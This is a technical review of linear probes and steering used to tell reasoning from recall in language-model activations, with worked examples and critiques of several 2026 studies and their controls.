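The number of markers per sentence can help sort one model's responses. Between two responses to the same question, the one with the higher rate is more likely to be wrong, so it is worth checking more closely. The comparison should exclude traces that hit the token limit, and each model family needs its own threshold.

The same idea can help choose among many attempts at a problem. Hwang and colleagues took 32 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, discarded the 20% with the least favourable balance of words, and combined the answers of the rest. Accuracy was 70.0% for QwQ-32B, compared with 63.3% under simple majority voting, and 56.7% for s1.1-32B, compared with 53.3%. These gains amount to two more problems solved for QwQ-32B and one more for s1.1-32B. R1-32B scored 60.0% with both methods.

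Markers can also reduce the computation needed for tests that force the model to answer partway through a trace. If the experimenter forces answers only before and after each marker, a trace with ten markers needs 20 forced answers, however many sentences it has. This shorter test will miss changes in the model's answer that no marker signals.

A marker count is a useful baseline for detectors that read activations. If a probe separates reasoning from recall no better than the count does, it may have learned little more than the vocabulary. But the count cannot show whether a model reasoned its way to an individual answer. A model could write "Wait, let me check" whether it worked out that Janet earns $18 or remembered it. Changing the number of eggs in the problem is still a better way to tell which it did.

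## Training a probe to separate reasoning from recall

A probe needs only the activations from one forward pass over the question, so a researcher can apply it before the model writes anything. To build one, they collect questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for recall, record the model's activations on both, and look for a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. Hong and colleagues did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, and call the resulting directions linear reasoning features.

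### Choosing questions, a position and a layer

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions of both kinds and label each one.
2. Set some of each kind aside for testing.
3. Run the model on every question and save the residual stream at one token position, in every layer.
4. For each layer, fit a direction that separates the two groups of training questions.
5. Choose the layer whose direction works best on training questions left out of the fit.
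6. Score the test questions with that direction.

Hong and colleagues labelled most of their questions by source. They counted all of GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM, as reasoning. They counted PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection, as recall. A probe trained on such labels can succeed by recognising the dataset. MMLU-Pro helps with this problem because its multiple-choice questions include both reasoning and recall in one format. GPT-4o scored these questions for reasoning, and Hong and colleagues counted those above 0.5 as reasoning and the rest as recall.

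They read the activations at the last token of the question, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. A position inside the chain of thought would be closer to where the model works through the problem, but a probe trained there could learn the style of the text instead of the difference between reasoning and recall.

The groups differed most clearly in the middle layers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that the choice of layer can matter less. It tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 400 questions from mathematics and trivia datasets and measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random reasoning question scores higher than a random recall question, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was already about 0.99 in the first of the model's 28 layers. Separation this early probably depends heavily on the wording of the questions.

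The test questions have to be independent of the training questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on every token of a chain of thought, which gave them around 200 activations per question. Activations from one chain resemble each other, so the researchers kept all of them on the same side of the train-test split. Question variants made from one template also need to stay on the same side.

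### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. If m₁ is the average activation over the reasoning questions and m₀ the average over the recall questions, the direction and the score of a new activation h are

r = m₁ − m₀  and  s = r̂ · (h − μ)

where r̂ is r divided by its length and μ is the average over all training questions. With groups of equal size, a positive score means that h lies closer to the reasoning average along this direction. Nabi subtracts μ in this way. Hong and colleagues use r̂ · h alone, and zero then marks the boundary only if it happens to fall between the groups.

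Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and constant b that make p = σ(w · h + b) match the labels. It minimises

J = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where N is the number of training questions and yᵢ is 1 for reasoning and 0 for recall. The sum makes J large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability, and the last term penalises large weights. The penalty matters because an activation contains thousands of numbers. With only a few hundred questions, a probe can usually find weights that fit any labels, including random ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried values of λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10³ and chose among them on questions that they had left out of the fit. They also rescaled every dimension to the same spread, so that the penalty would treat all dimensions alike.

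An example with two numbers per activation shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose two reasoning questions have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two recall questions have (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so r = (4, 0), r̂ = (1, 0) and μ = (3, 2). A new question has the activation (4, 4). Subtracting μ gives (1, 2), and the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which suggests reasoning.

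Logistic regression on the same four points, with μ subtracted and λ = 0.01, gives w ≈ (2.21, −1.27) and b = 0. For the new question, w · (1, 2) ≈ −0.33 and p ≈ 0.42, which suggests recall. The methods disagree because the two numbers rise together within each group. The second number has the same average in both groups, but a high value suggests that the first number is high for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Logistic regression corrects for this, unlike the difference in means. Finding out which rule works better requires testing both on held-out labeled questions.

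Real activations show the same effect to varying degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In both of their models, the logistic weights had a median similarity of 0.30 or less with a vector almost identical to the difference in means. The weights also changed more than that vector did when they refitted the probe on different questions. In Nabi's experiment, the two directions were much closer, with an average similarity of 0.85. Each classified 99.75% of held-out questions correctly at its best layer, though a classifier that saw only the words reached 96%. Logistic regression is therefore a reasonable choice for classifying questions, while the difference in means gives a steadier direction for steering.

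A direction found in one version of a model may not work in another. Nabi also examined a version of Qwen3-0.6B that someone else had trained further on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The differences in means from the original and retrained versions had an average similarity of only 0.45, yet a probe fitted to the retrained version still classified 99.5% of questions correctly. Nabi did not report how well the old direction classified the new activations. It may have kept working, because quite different directions can separate the same groups, but retraining a model is still a reason to refit the probe or at least test it again.

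### The separation that Hong and colleagues found

Hong and colleagues plotted the four base models' activations along the two axes on which they varied most. In each plot, a straight line divided the reasoning questions from the recall questions. Mathematics problems in several languages fell on the same side as the English ones, and Chinese humanities questions fell with English trivia, so language alone cannot explain the division. In three of the four families, the base and instruction-tuned versions gave very similar results, so Hong and colleagues think the direction may arise during pretraining. They show the separation mainly in plots and don't give the share of held-out questions that the direction classifies correctly.

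Their main numerical evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, where they compared each question's projection on the direction, r̂ · h, with its GPT-4o score. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.840 for the LLaMA3-8B base model and 0.752 for the Mistral-7B base model. They conclude that the direction tracks a gradual scale from recall to reasoning.

The correlations alone are not enough to support this conclusion. Suppose half the questions belong to each group, and a probe ranks every reasoning question above every recall question but orders the questions within each group at random. Its Spearman correlation with the scores would still be about 0.75. The correlation for Mistral is therefore consistent with a probe that separates the two groups well but doesn't measure degrees of reasoning. The correlation for LLaMA is higher, and its projections tend to rise from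 one score to the next, so the evidence for a gradual scale is stronger for that model.

The correlations may also be too high because Hong and colleagues used the same scores to divide the questions from which they computed the direction. They describe separate validation and test questions only for their steering experiments. If they measured the correlations on questions they had also used to compute the direction, some of the agreement comes from fitting the direction to those questions.

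Coding tasks also test the gradual scale. Problems from MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming tasks, lay near the boundary in both LLaMA and Mistral. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that programming needs both recall and reasoning. But a prompt that resembles neither group of training questions could also land between them. A better test would check whether coding problems that need a lot of reasoning fall on the opposite side of the boundary from those that need little.

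### What the GPT-4o labels measure

All MMLU-Pro questions have the same format, so the correlation within that benchmark partly addresses the concern that the probe only detects format. The correlation could still come from subject matter or the presence of numbers, and the instructions that Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o make both part of the label.

The instructions add 0.5 to a question's score if it contains numerical values or percentages, and another 0.3 for each calculation step. A question with a number in it therefore starts at the cut-off, and one calculation takes it over. The instructions subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A score of 0 covers both pure factual recall and inference about the humanities. One worked example is a legal question about whether an injured neighbour can recover damages from the owner of a building. The question is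 described as needing several steps of reasoning, but it would count as recall because it scores only 0.35 for belonging to the humanities.

A probe that detected only digits and scientific vocabulary would agree with many of these labels. Hong and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that human ratings of sampled questions correlated strongly with GPT-4o's scores. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o scored carelessly, but people may also associate reasoning with calculation. A more informative test would use legal and historical questions that require several steps, scored under instructions that do not mention numbers or subject.

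### Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation test whether the direction plays a causal role. With h′ as the changed activation, the formulas are:

- steering: h′ = h + αr
- ablation: h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the two-number example, steering the recall activation (2, 3) with α = 0.5 gives (4, 3), crossing the boundary at 3. Ablation turns (4, 4) into (0, 4). The first number is then below even the recall average of 1, so a drop in performance after ablation could come from pushing the activation to an extreme rather than from removing information. Replacing the projection with its average over all questions would avoid this.

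Hong and colleagues steered the base models in one layer, at every token of the question. They used positive values of α for reasoning questions and negative values for recall questions. They tried values in steps of 0.05 and picked the one that worked best on validation questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
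|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

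Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in two. Choosing the strength on validation questions makes this result more likely, because it tends to screen out harmful values, and a strength near zero leaves the model almost unchanged. Some gains are also small. OLMo2's gain of 0.8 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, amounts to about 11 more correct answers.

The gains of 12.6 and 15.5 points for Gemma on MMLU-Pro are too large to dismiss in this way, but they may have another cause. The models could write only 200 tokens, so steering that made answers shorter or easier to extract would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Steering with random directions of the same length, tuned the same way, would show how much of the gain depends on this direction, but the table includes no such comparison. The method also took the sign of α from each question's label,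 so anyone using it on unlabelled questions would first have to decide whether each one called for reasoning.

Applying the same steering to different datasets gives more convincing evidence. Hong and colleagues varied α on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with 50 template-generated variants of each of 100 problems. Positive values improved accuracy on both. Negative values reduced it more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where accuracy rose slightly at α = −0.05. On the recall questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy improved steadily as α became more negative. If subtracting the direction simply damaged the model, it would not produce this pattern. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could rely on memory there. That is plausible, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty, and the same disturbance could reduce accuracy more on a harder set.

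Hong and colleagues also took 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose projection onto the direction fell on the opposite side from the GPT-4o label. After they steered the activations to the labelled side, the model answered 21% correctly. One question asked how fast a sound wave travels through air if its frequency is four times that of another wave. The model had reasoned that it travels at a quarter of the other wave's speed. When steered towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency. But accuracy started at zero because the questions were selected for their wrong answers, so almost any change to the answers could improve it. Random guessing among ten options would get about 10% right.

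An informal replication, *Run time steering can surpass post training reasoning task*, reports a similar separation in small Llama 3.2 models. Steering raised a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro above that of its instruction-tuned version. The replication did not include random directions either, and it used only this benchmark.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found no benefit from a shared direction, but they built and used theirs differently. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, prompting the models to answer without steps. They then used activation patching, copying activations from a chain-of-thought run into the run without steps, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. A direction built from a question's own successful and failed activations raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Averaging these directions over a whole task left accuracy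 at 46%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to build the directions for individual questions. Each direction could therefore encode the answer itself, which makes their result for these questions hard to interpret as improved reasoning. The failure of the averaged direction does not contradict Hong and colleagues, who added a vector to the activation and left the rest of it in place. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead turned the last activation until it pointed entirely along the new direction, so an averaged direction would replace much of the activation's information about the particular question.

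### What the question calls for and what the model does

Even a direction with a causal role may not show how the model produced a given answer. Hong and colleagues read the activations before the model starts its answer, so their probe may show only whether the question requires reasoning or recall. The model may then reason badly, or recall an answer it should have worked out.

The 16-egg and 17-egg versions of the problem about Janet's ducks differ by one number and call for the same calculation, so the probe would probably give them nearly the same score. But a model that has memorised the original 16-egg version may recall its answer, 18, and calculate 20 for the 17-egg version. Hong and colleagues noticed that some questions from reasoning datasets fell on the recall side, and they suspected memorisation. To confirm it, they would have had to change those questions and check whether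 the model repeated its old answers. They instead compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic as whole datasets.

Labels based on the model's responses to edited questions would reflect its behaviour more closely. The researcher would take problems of one type, sort them by whether the model adjusts its answer to fit an edit or repeats the old one, and train the probe on activations for the original versions. Both groups would contain similar numbers and vocabulary, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising mathematics. It might still detect only that a question is familiar, which would help to predict recall but would not reveal a calculation.

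Mehrafarin and Konstas used patching labels, which also depend on what the model does. Their logistic probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. These scores are well below Nabi's near-perfect separation of mathematics from trivia, as expected, since both groups of activations in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study came from the same chains of thought. But the labels show only whether an activation leads to the correct answer, which can happen whether the model worked the answer out or remembered it.

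## Checking what a probe has learned

A probe can classify every held-out question correctly without having learned anything about reasoning. If the groups of questions come from different datasets, as most of Hong and colleagues' questions did, the probe can tell them apart by any difference between the datasets. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a probe's score can look perfect.

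One study probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must hold if the premises do, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence. The study took 250 questions for each kind from a different benchmark and labelled each question according to its benchmark. The deduction questions came from LogiQA 2.0, the induction questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and the abduction questions from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains two observations.

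The model answered 86% of the 750 questions correctly with its thinking mode switched off. Sahoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to classify the kind of reasoning from the activation at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the activations at the last token could differ only after attention had brought in information from the question. The late rise in accuracy may therefore not be a sign of deeper processing.

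Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a linear regression to predict each activation from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction from the activation. A probe trained on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

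### What the subtraction removes

This conclusion does not follow, because source and label are the same variable. Every LogiQA question counts as deduction, and every deduction question comes from LogiQA. Suppose the activations were single numbers: 9 and 11 for deduction, 5 and 7 for induction, 1 and 3 for abduction. A regression on source predicts the group averages of 10, 6 and 2. Subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 in every group, so the groups become identical whether they differed because of format, subject or reasoning.

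The same happens with thousands of numbers per activation. A three-way logistic probe adjusts its weights wₖ for each kind k until the gradient

∂J/∂wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ) rᵢ + λwₖ

is zero. Here rᵢ is what remains of activation i after the subtraction, pᵢₖ is the probability that the probe gives to kind k, and yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. With all weights at zero and groups of equal size, every pᵢₖ is 1/3. The sum is then a third of the total of all the remainders minus the total for kind k. Both totals are zero because the regression has removed each group's average, so the best linear probe ignores the activations and guesses. Sahoo and colleagues used a regression that shrinks its estimates slightly, and they tested on questions left out of the probe's training, which can explain why they got 33.5% and not exactly 33.3%.

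Because this dataset cannot separate format from reasoning, regressing out the source was almost certain to bring accuracy close to chance, even if Qwen3-14B represents deduction and induction quite differently. The result therefore does not show that the activations contain no sign of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that to future work.

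The other checks don't settle the question either. A probe for the source also reached 100%, but its labels were the same labels under different names. With only the two benchmarks that have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the result, though subject and vocabulary still could.

They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, but it should have been able to reach 66.7%. The 750 questions are split equally among abduction, deduction and induction. Two options always mean abduction, so the classifier should get all 250 of those questions right. Four options mean deduction or induction, and always guessing one of them gets another 250 right. A classifier that gives every question the same label would score 33.3%, so this one may not have received the number of options correctly.

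In the steering test, they added the direction from one kind's average to another's while the model worked on up to 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same strength. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one answer. The lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and reaching it required that no random direction match the real one. The test was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

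Finally, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three kinds and assigned each response to the closest one. The assignments matched the labels 42.5% of the time, which they call only slightly above chance. They infer that the model uses much the same strategy throughout. But with several hundred responses, chance alone would rarely give a figure more than four points from 33.3%, so the assignments do match the labels to some extent, though a shared topic or vocabulary may be the reason.

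### Crossing format with reasoning

To separate format from reasoning, researchers have to vary them independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for another property, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions also have a rigid layout, so Devbunova built four sets of prompts:

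- benchmark questions in their usual format
- casual opening lines from a dialogue benchmark
- ordinary user requests
- user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions

Devbunova sampled the ordinary requests to match the benchmark questions in length, then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on only the usual benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the crossed probe on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified held-out prompts as evaluations.

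| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual benchmark prompts | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the cells, the standard probe responded mainly to format and the crossed probe mainly to purpose. For the standard probe, changing the purpose from a user request to an evaluation while holding the format fixed raised the rate by ½[(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)], or about 2 points. Changing the format from casual to benchmark while holding the purpose fixed raised it by ½[(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)], or about 97 points. For the crossed probe, the effects were about 96 points for purpose and 3 for format.

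The standard probe had clearly learned the format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so formality doesn't explain the errors. The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret because it was trained on examples from all four sets. It could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style separately. A stronger test would keep one set out of training or add a format that is new to the probe.

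A crossed version of Sahoo and colleagues' experiment would use deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same subjects. A deductive question might be "If all of Janet's ducks lay eggs and Daisy is one of her ducks, does Daisy lay eggs?" An inductive question might be "If the twenty ducks Janet has owned all laid eggs, will the next one?" An abductive question might be "If Janet finds an egg in a locked shed, which explanation fits best?" The experimenter would write each question with two options, with four options and with none, and vary phrases such as "all" or "best explains" that give away the kind of reasoning. The experimenter would then train the probe on some formats and subjects and test it on others.

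A probe that had learned the kind of reasoning would still identify that reasoning in the new format, while one that had learned only the format or subject would fall to chance or make errors that follow the format. For the broader contrast between reasoning and recall, the labels should come from edited questions, and every format should include examples of both labels.

### A sequence of controls

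A crossed design is expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks as well. In a workable order, they are:

1. Keep everything that comes from one question on the same side of the train-test split, including rewordings, repeated answers and the steps of one trace.
2. Train the same probe on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on held-out questions should be close to chance.
3. Train a classifier on the text alone, first with word counts and then with a fine-tuned language model. Give it simple facts about the question, such as its length.
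4. Train the probe on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. These activations still depend on the words in the prompt, so a high score there reveals a shortcut that needs no trained model.
5. Match the groups in format, length and number of options, or cross these properties with the label.
6. Apply the probe without refitting it to new prompt templates, paraphrases and languages.
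7. Compare answers to the same question, so that its difficulty and subject cannot affect the result.
8. Steer or ablate along the probe's direction, and repeat this with many random directions of the same length.

Shuffled labels come from an idea that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In their control tasks, each word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They call the gap between the accuracies selectivity:

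selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A large gap between a probe's performance on real and shuffled labels shows that the probe can't fit just any set of labels. A confound could still explain the gap, because a probe that detects which dataset a text came from, rather than reasoning, would also fail on shuffled labels. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a test of this kind (p < 0.0002).

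When every question is new, a control probe cannot memorise anything that would help with the test questions, so a score above chance may mean that something in the procedure is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports selectivity between 0.302 and 0.361 for probes with accuracy of at least 0.969. If both figures come from the same questions, the control scored between about 0.61 and 0.70, although guessing would give 0.5. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that probes with shuffled labels picked the best of several answers 33% to 42% of the time, when chance was 28%, and could not explain why. Comparing a probe with its own control is therefore safer than comparing it with theoretical chance.

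In their other, more informative controls, Ding and Zhang asked eight models yes-or-no questions about worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, so it could not succeed by learning which answers sound plausible. On 80 contradictory questions, the probe recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9% of the time for every model. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

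One experiment tested whether a model used this information by removing a direction from its activations and comparing its next-token probabilities on 30 pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped. The difference within pairs shrank by 96.3%. It shrank by 31.7% when the direction removed was built from nonsense questions, and barely changed when it was random. But steering along the original direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Removing a direction can therefore greatly reduce a difference in the model's probabilities even when steering along it barely changes accuracy, so it is worth running both tests.

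### When the wording changes

The AUROC that Nabi reported, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual score for a probe. One way to calculate it is to compare every positive example with every negative one:

AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, sᵢ is a positive example's score and sⱼ is a negative example's score. The function c is 1 if sᵢ is higher, ½ if they are equal and 0 if sᵢ is lower. Suppose a probe gives three reasoning questions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two recall questions scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The reasoning question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

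AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new prompt template halved all five scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify every question as recall. Anyone who uses a probe on new prompts therefore has to check the threshold separately. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for probes that detect harmful requests, a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another.

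That study's results also depended heavily on the choice of test prompts. The probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A reasoning probe could similarly flag a trivia question because it contains many numbers.

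A probe's performance can fall close to chance on paraphrased questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction for honesty in models from five architectures. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing a few words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating a question into another language and back, which would be surprising if the drop depended on the amount of rewording. The paraphrases came from held-out questions, so testing the direction on those questions in their original wording would show how much of the drop paraphrasing caused.

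*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) probed for relations between concepts and tested queries in different languages. In Gemma-2, scores averaged 12.5 points lower for queries in Spanish and Italian than for those in English and Chinese. In Llama-3.1, only Italian lowered scores, by 6.7 points. These drops are smaller than those from paraphrasing, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the property, the models and the score all differ.

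These experiments show how large the problem can be, but not how large it is for probes that distinguish reasoning from recall, because none of them tested such a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable procedure. It trains probes on one standard prompt, applies them unchanged to a shorter version and a more explicit one, and compares each probe's scores on these with its score on the standard prompt. Retraining for every template would hide the problem, because each new probe could learn its own template's shortcuts.

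### Predicting which steps a model needs

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled study that labels reasoning steps by what happens when they are removed. It covers five reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems from HARP and MATH-500. All the steps compared came from traces for the same kind of problem, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the dataset.

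They call a step important if the model needs it to reach the correct answer. They measured whether a shortened trace T still works in two ways. Its sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct. Its attainability is

A(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full)) / (PPL(answer) − PPL(full))

where PPL, perplexity, measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The full trace scores 1, and stating the correct answer immediately after the question scores 0. Without this second measure, a trace that consisted only of "The answer is 18" would count as perfectly good reasoning. The procedure was:

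1. Keep problems that the model solves with its trace but gets wrong in at least four of five attempts without it.
2. Delete steps that give away the answer on their own, and cut the trace at the earliest point where it is enough to reach the answer.
3. Use gradients, which measure how strongly one step affects the probability of another, to find the steps that influence the answer. Label the rest removable.
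4. Delete the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. Restore a step if sufficiency or attainability falls below 0.8.
5. Label the steps that survive important. Give no label to those deleted in step 4.

Deleting groups of steps in this way handles redundancy better than deleting a single step, because the model can no longer recover a deleted result from another step that repeats it.

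The probe was a small neural network whose input was one step's activations from all layers, averaged over the step's tokens. With equal numbers of important and removable steps, it classified at least 80% of them correctly in every model. Since a transformer's activations at a step depend only on the text up to that point, the probe predicted a step's importance without information about how later steps used it.

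Nikankin and colleagues ran several of the controls described above. When the model read a step without the question and earlier steps, the probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points according to their summary, although their detailed results imply drops of 8 to 25 points. A regression on surface features such as position, length and number of digits did much worse than the probe. A probe on a randomly initialised model also did much worse, although it still beat chance. The original probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting only a step's vocabulary.

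Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text alone, was right at most 60% of the time. This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled steps, whereas Gemini had only written instructions. Those instructions also set a slightly different task, which was to judge whether later sentences would lose their logical support, not whether the model would still reach the answer. The text classifiers that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same labels are a fairer comparison, and they did better than Gemini but worse than the probe.

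The probe might have learned to predict gradients inside the model instead of the need for a step, because the labels depended partly on those gradients and the probe read activations from the same model. To check, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by deleting steps in random order. With these labels, the probes reached 80% to 83% on HARP and 75% to 80% on MATH-500. Several of the MATH-500 figures are five or six points lower than before, but most of the signal remained. On purely random labels, the probes performed at chance.

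Other choices probably raised the scores. Leaving out steps of intermediate importance makes the classification easier. Nikankin and colleagues also describe an 80/20 split by labelled step rather than by problem, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and test sets. They trained each probe for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and reported the best test accuracy from any epoch. Splitting by problem and choosing the epoch on separate data would remove the last two sources of bias.

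When a different model read the same traces, a probe on its activations predicted the labels about as well as a probe on the original model. Nikankin and colleagues think this suggests that models share a notion of importance. It also means that a capable reader can recover the information from the text, even if Gemini did not when asked. The results are therefore good evidence that activations contain usable information about which steps matter, but weaker evidence that the probe detects something specific to how the original model reasoned.

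### How question difficulty inflates a score

A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may have learned only which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, and a probe gives every attempt at the easy question a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Pairing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The correct attempt scores higher in 81 pairs, lower in one and the same in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

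Kirin found a less extreme version of this in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only answers in which an automatic check found no stated conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

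That baseline had no information about question difficulty. Prompt length and the number of deduction steps in the proof alone reached 0.686 on the same answers. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added facts about each one to the baseline, including its proof depth and number of rules. Most of the apparent advantage of reading activations disappeared, with the baseline scoring 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109).

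Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from held-out questions, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline, so the activations contained information besides difficulty. But a classifier that used only word counts from the same text did just as well, at 75%, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer activations to text.

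The probe also did better on pairs where the incorrect answer appeared earlier than the correct one. It was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. It may therefore have detected the model reaching an answer early rather than an error in the logic. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result. On GSM8K, the probe was right in only 53% of within-question pairs, which is consistent with chance.

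Kirin's earlier tests cut each response at the line that announces the final answer, but 56% of the responses to one set of 510 questions had stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe that reads such text may only be checking the stated conclusion. Cutting GSM8K responses at the first appearance of the correct number caused another problem, because where the cut fell depended on the label.

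Kirin also combined activations with simple features incorrectly. Compressing them together left the simple features with almost no weight, because they were a handful of numbers among 24,576, so the combined probe behaved as if it had only the activations. Compressing the activations first and adding the simple features afterwards fixed this. Anyone who reports that activations add to a text baseline should check that the combined probe could use both.

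### The role of position in a trace

Position is a confound for any probe applied to a chain of thought, because many properties change between the beginning and end of the chain. A probe for whether a model has settled on its answer could do fairly well by estimating how much of the chain has passed.

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to estimate how far through a reasoning trace a token is. They divided each mathematics trace into ten equal parts and labelled each token with the part it came from, so the label for token k in a trace of m tokens depends only on k/m. The best probes for three small models were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

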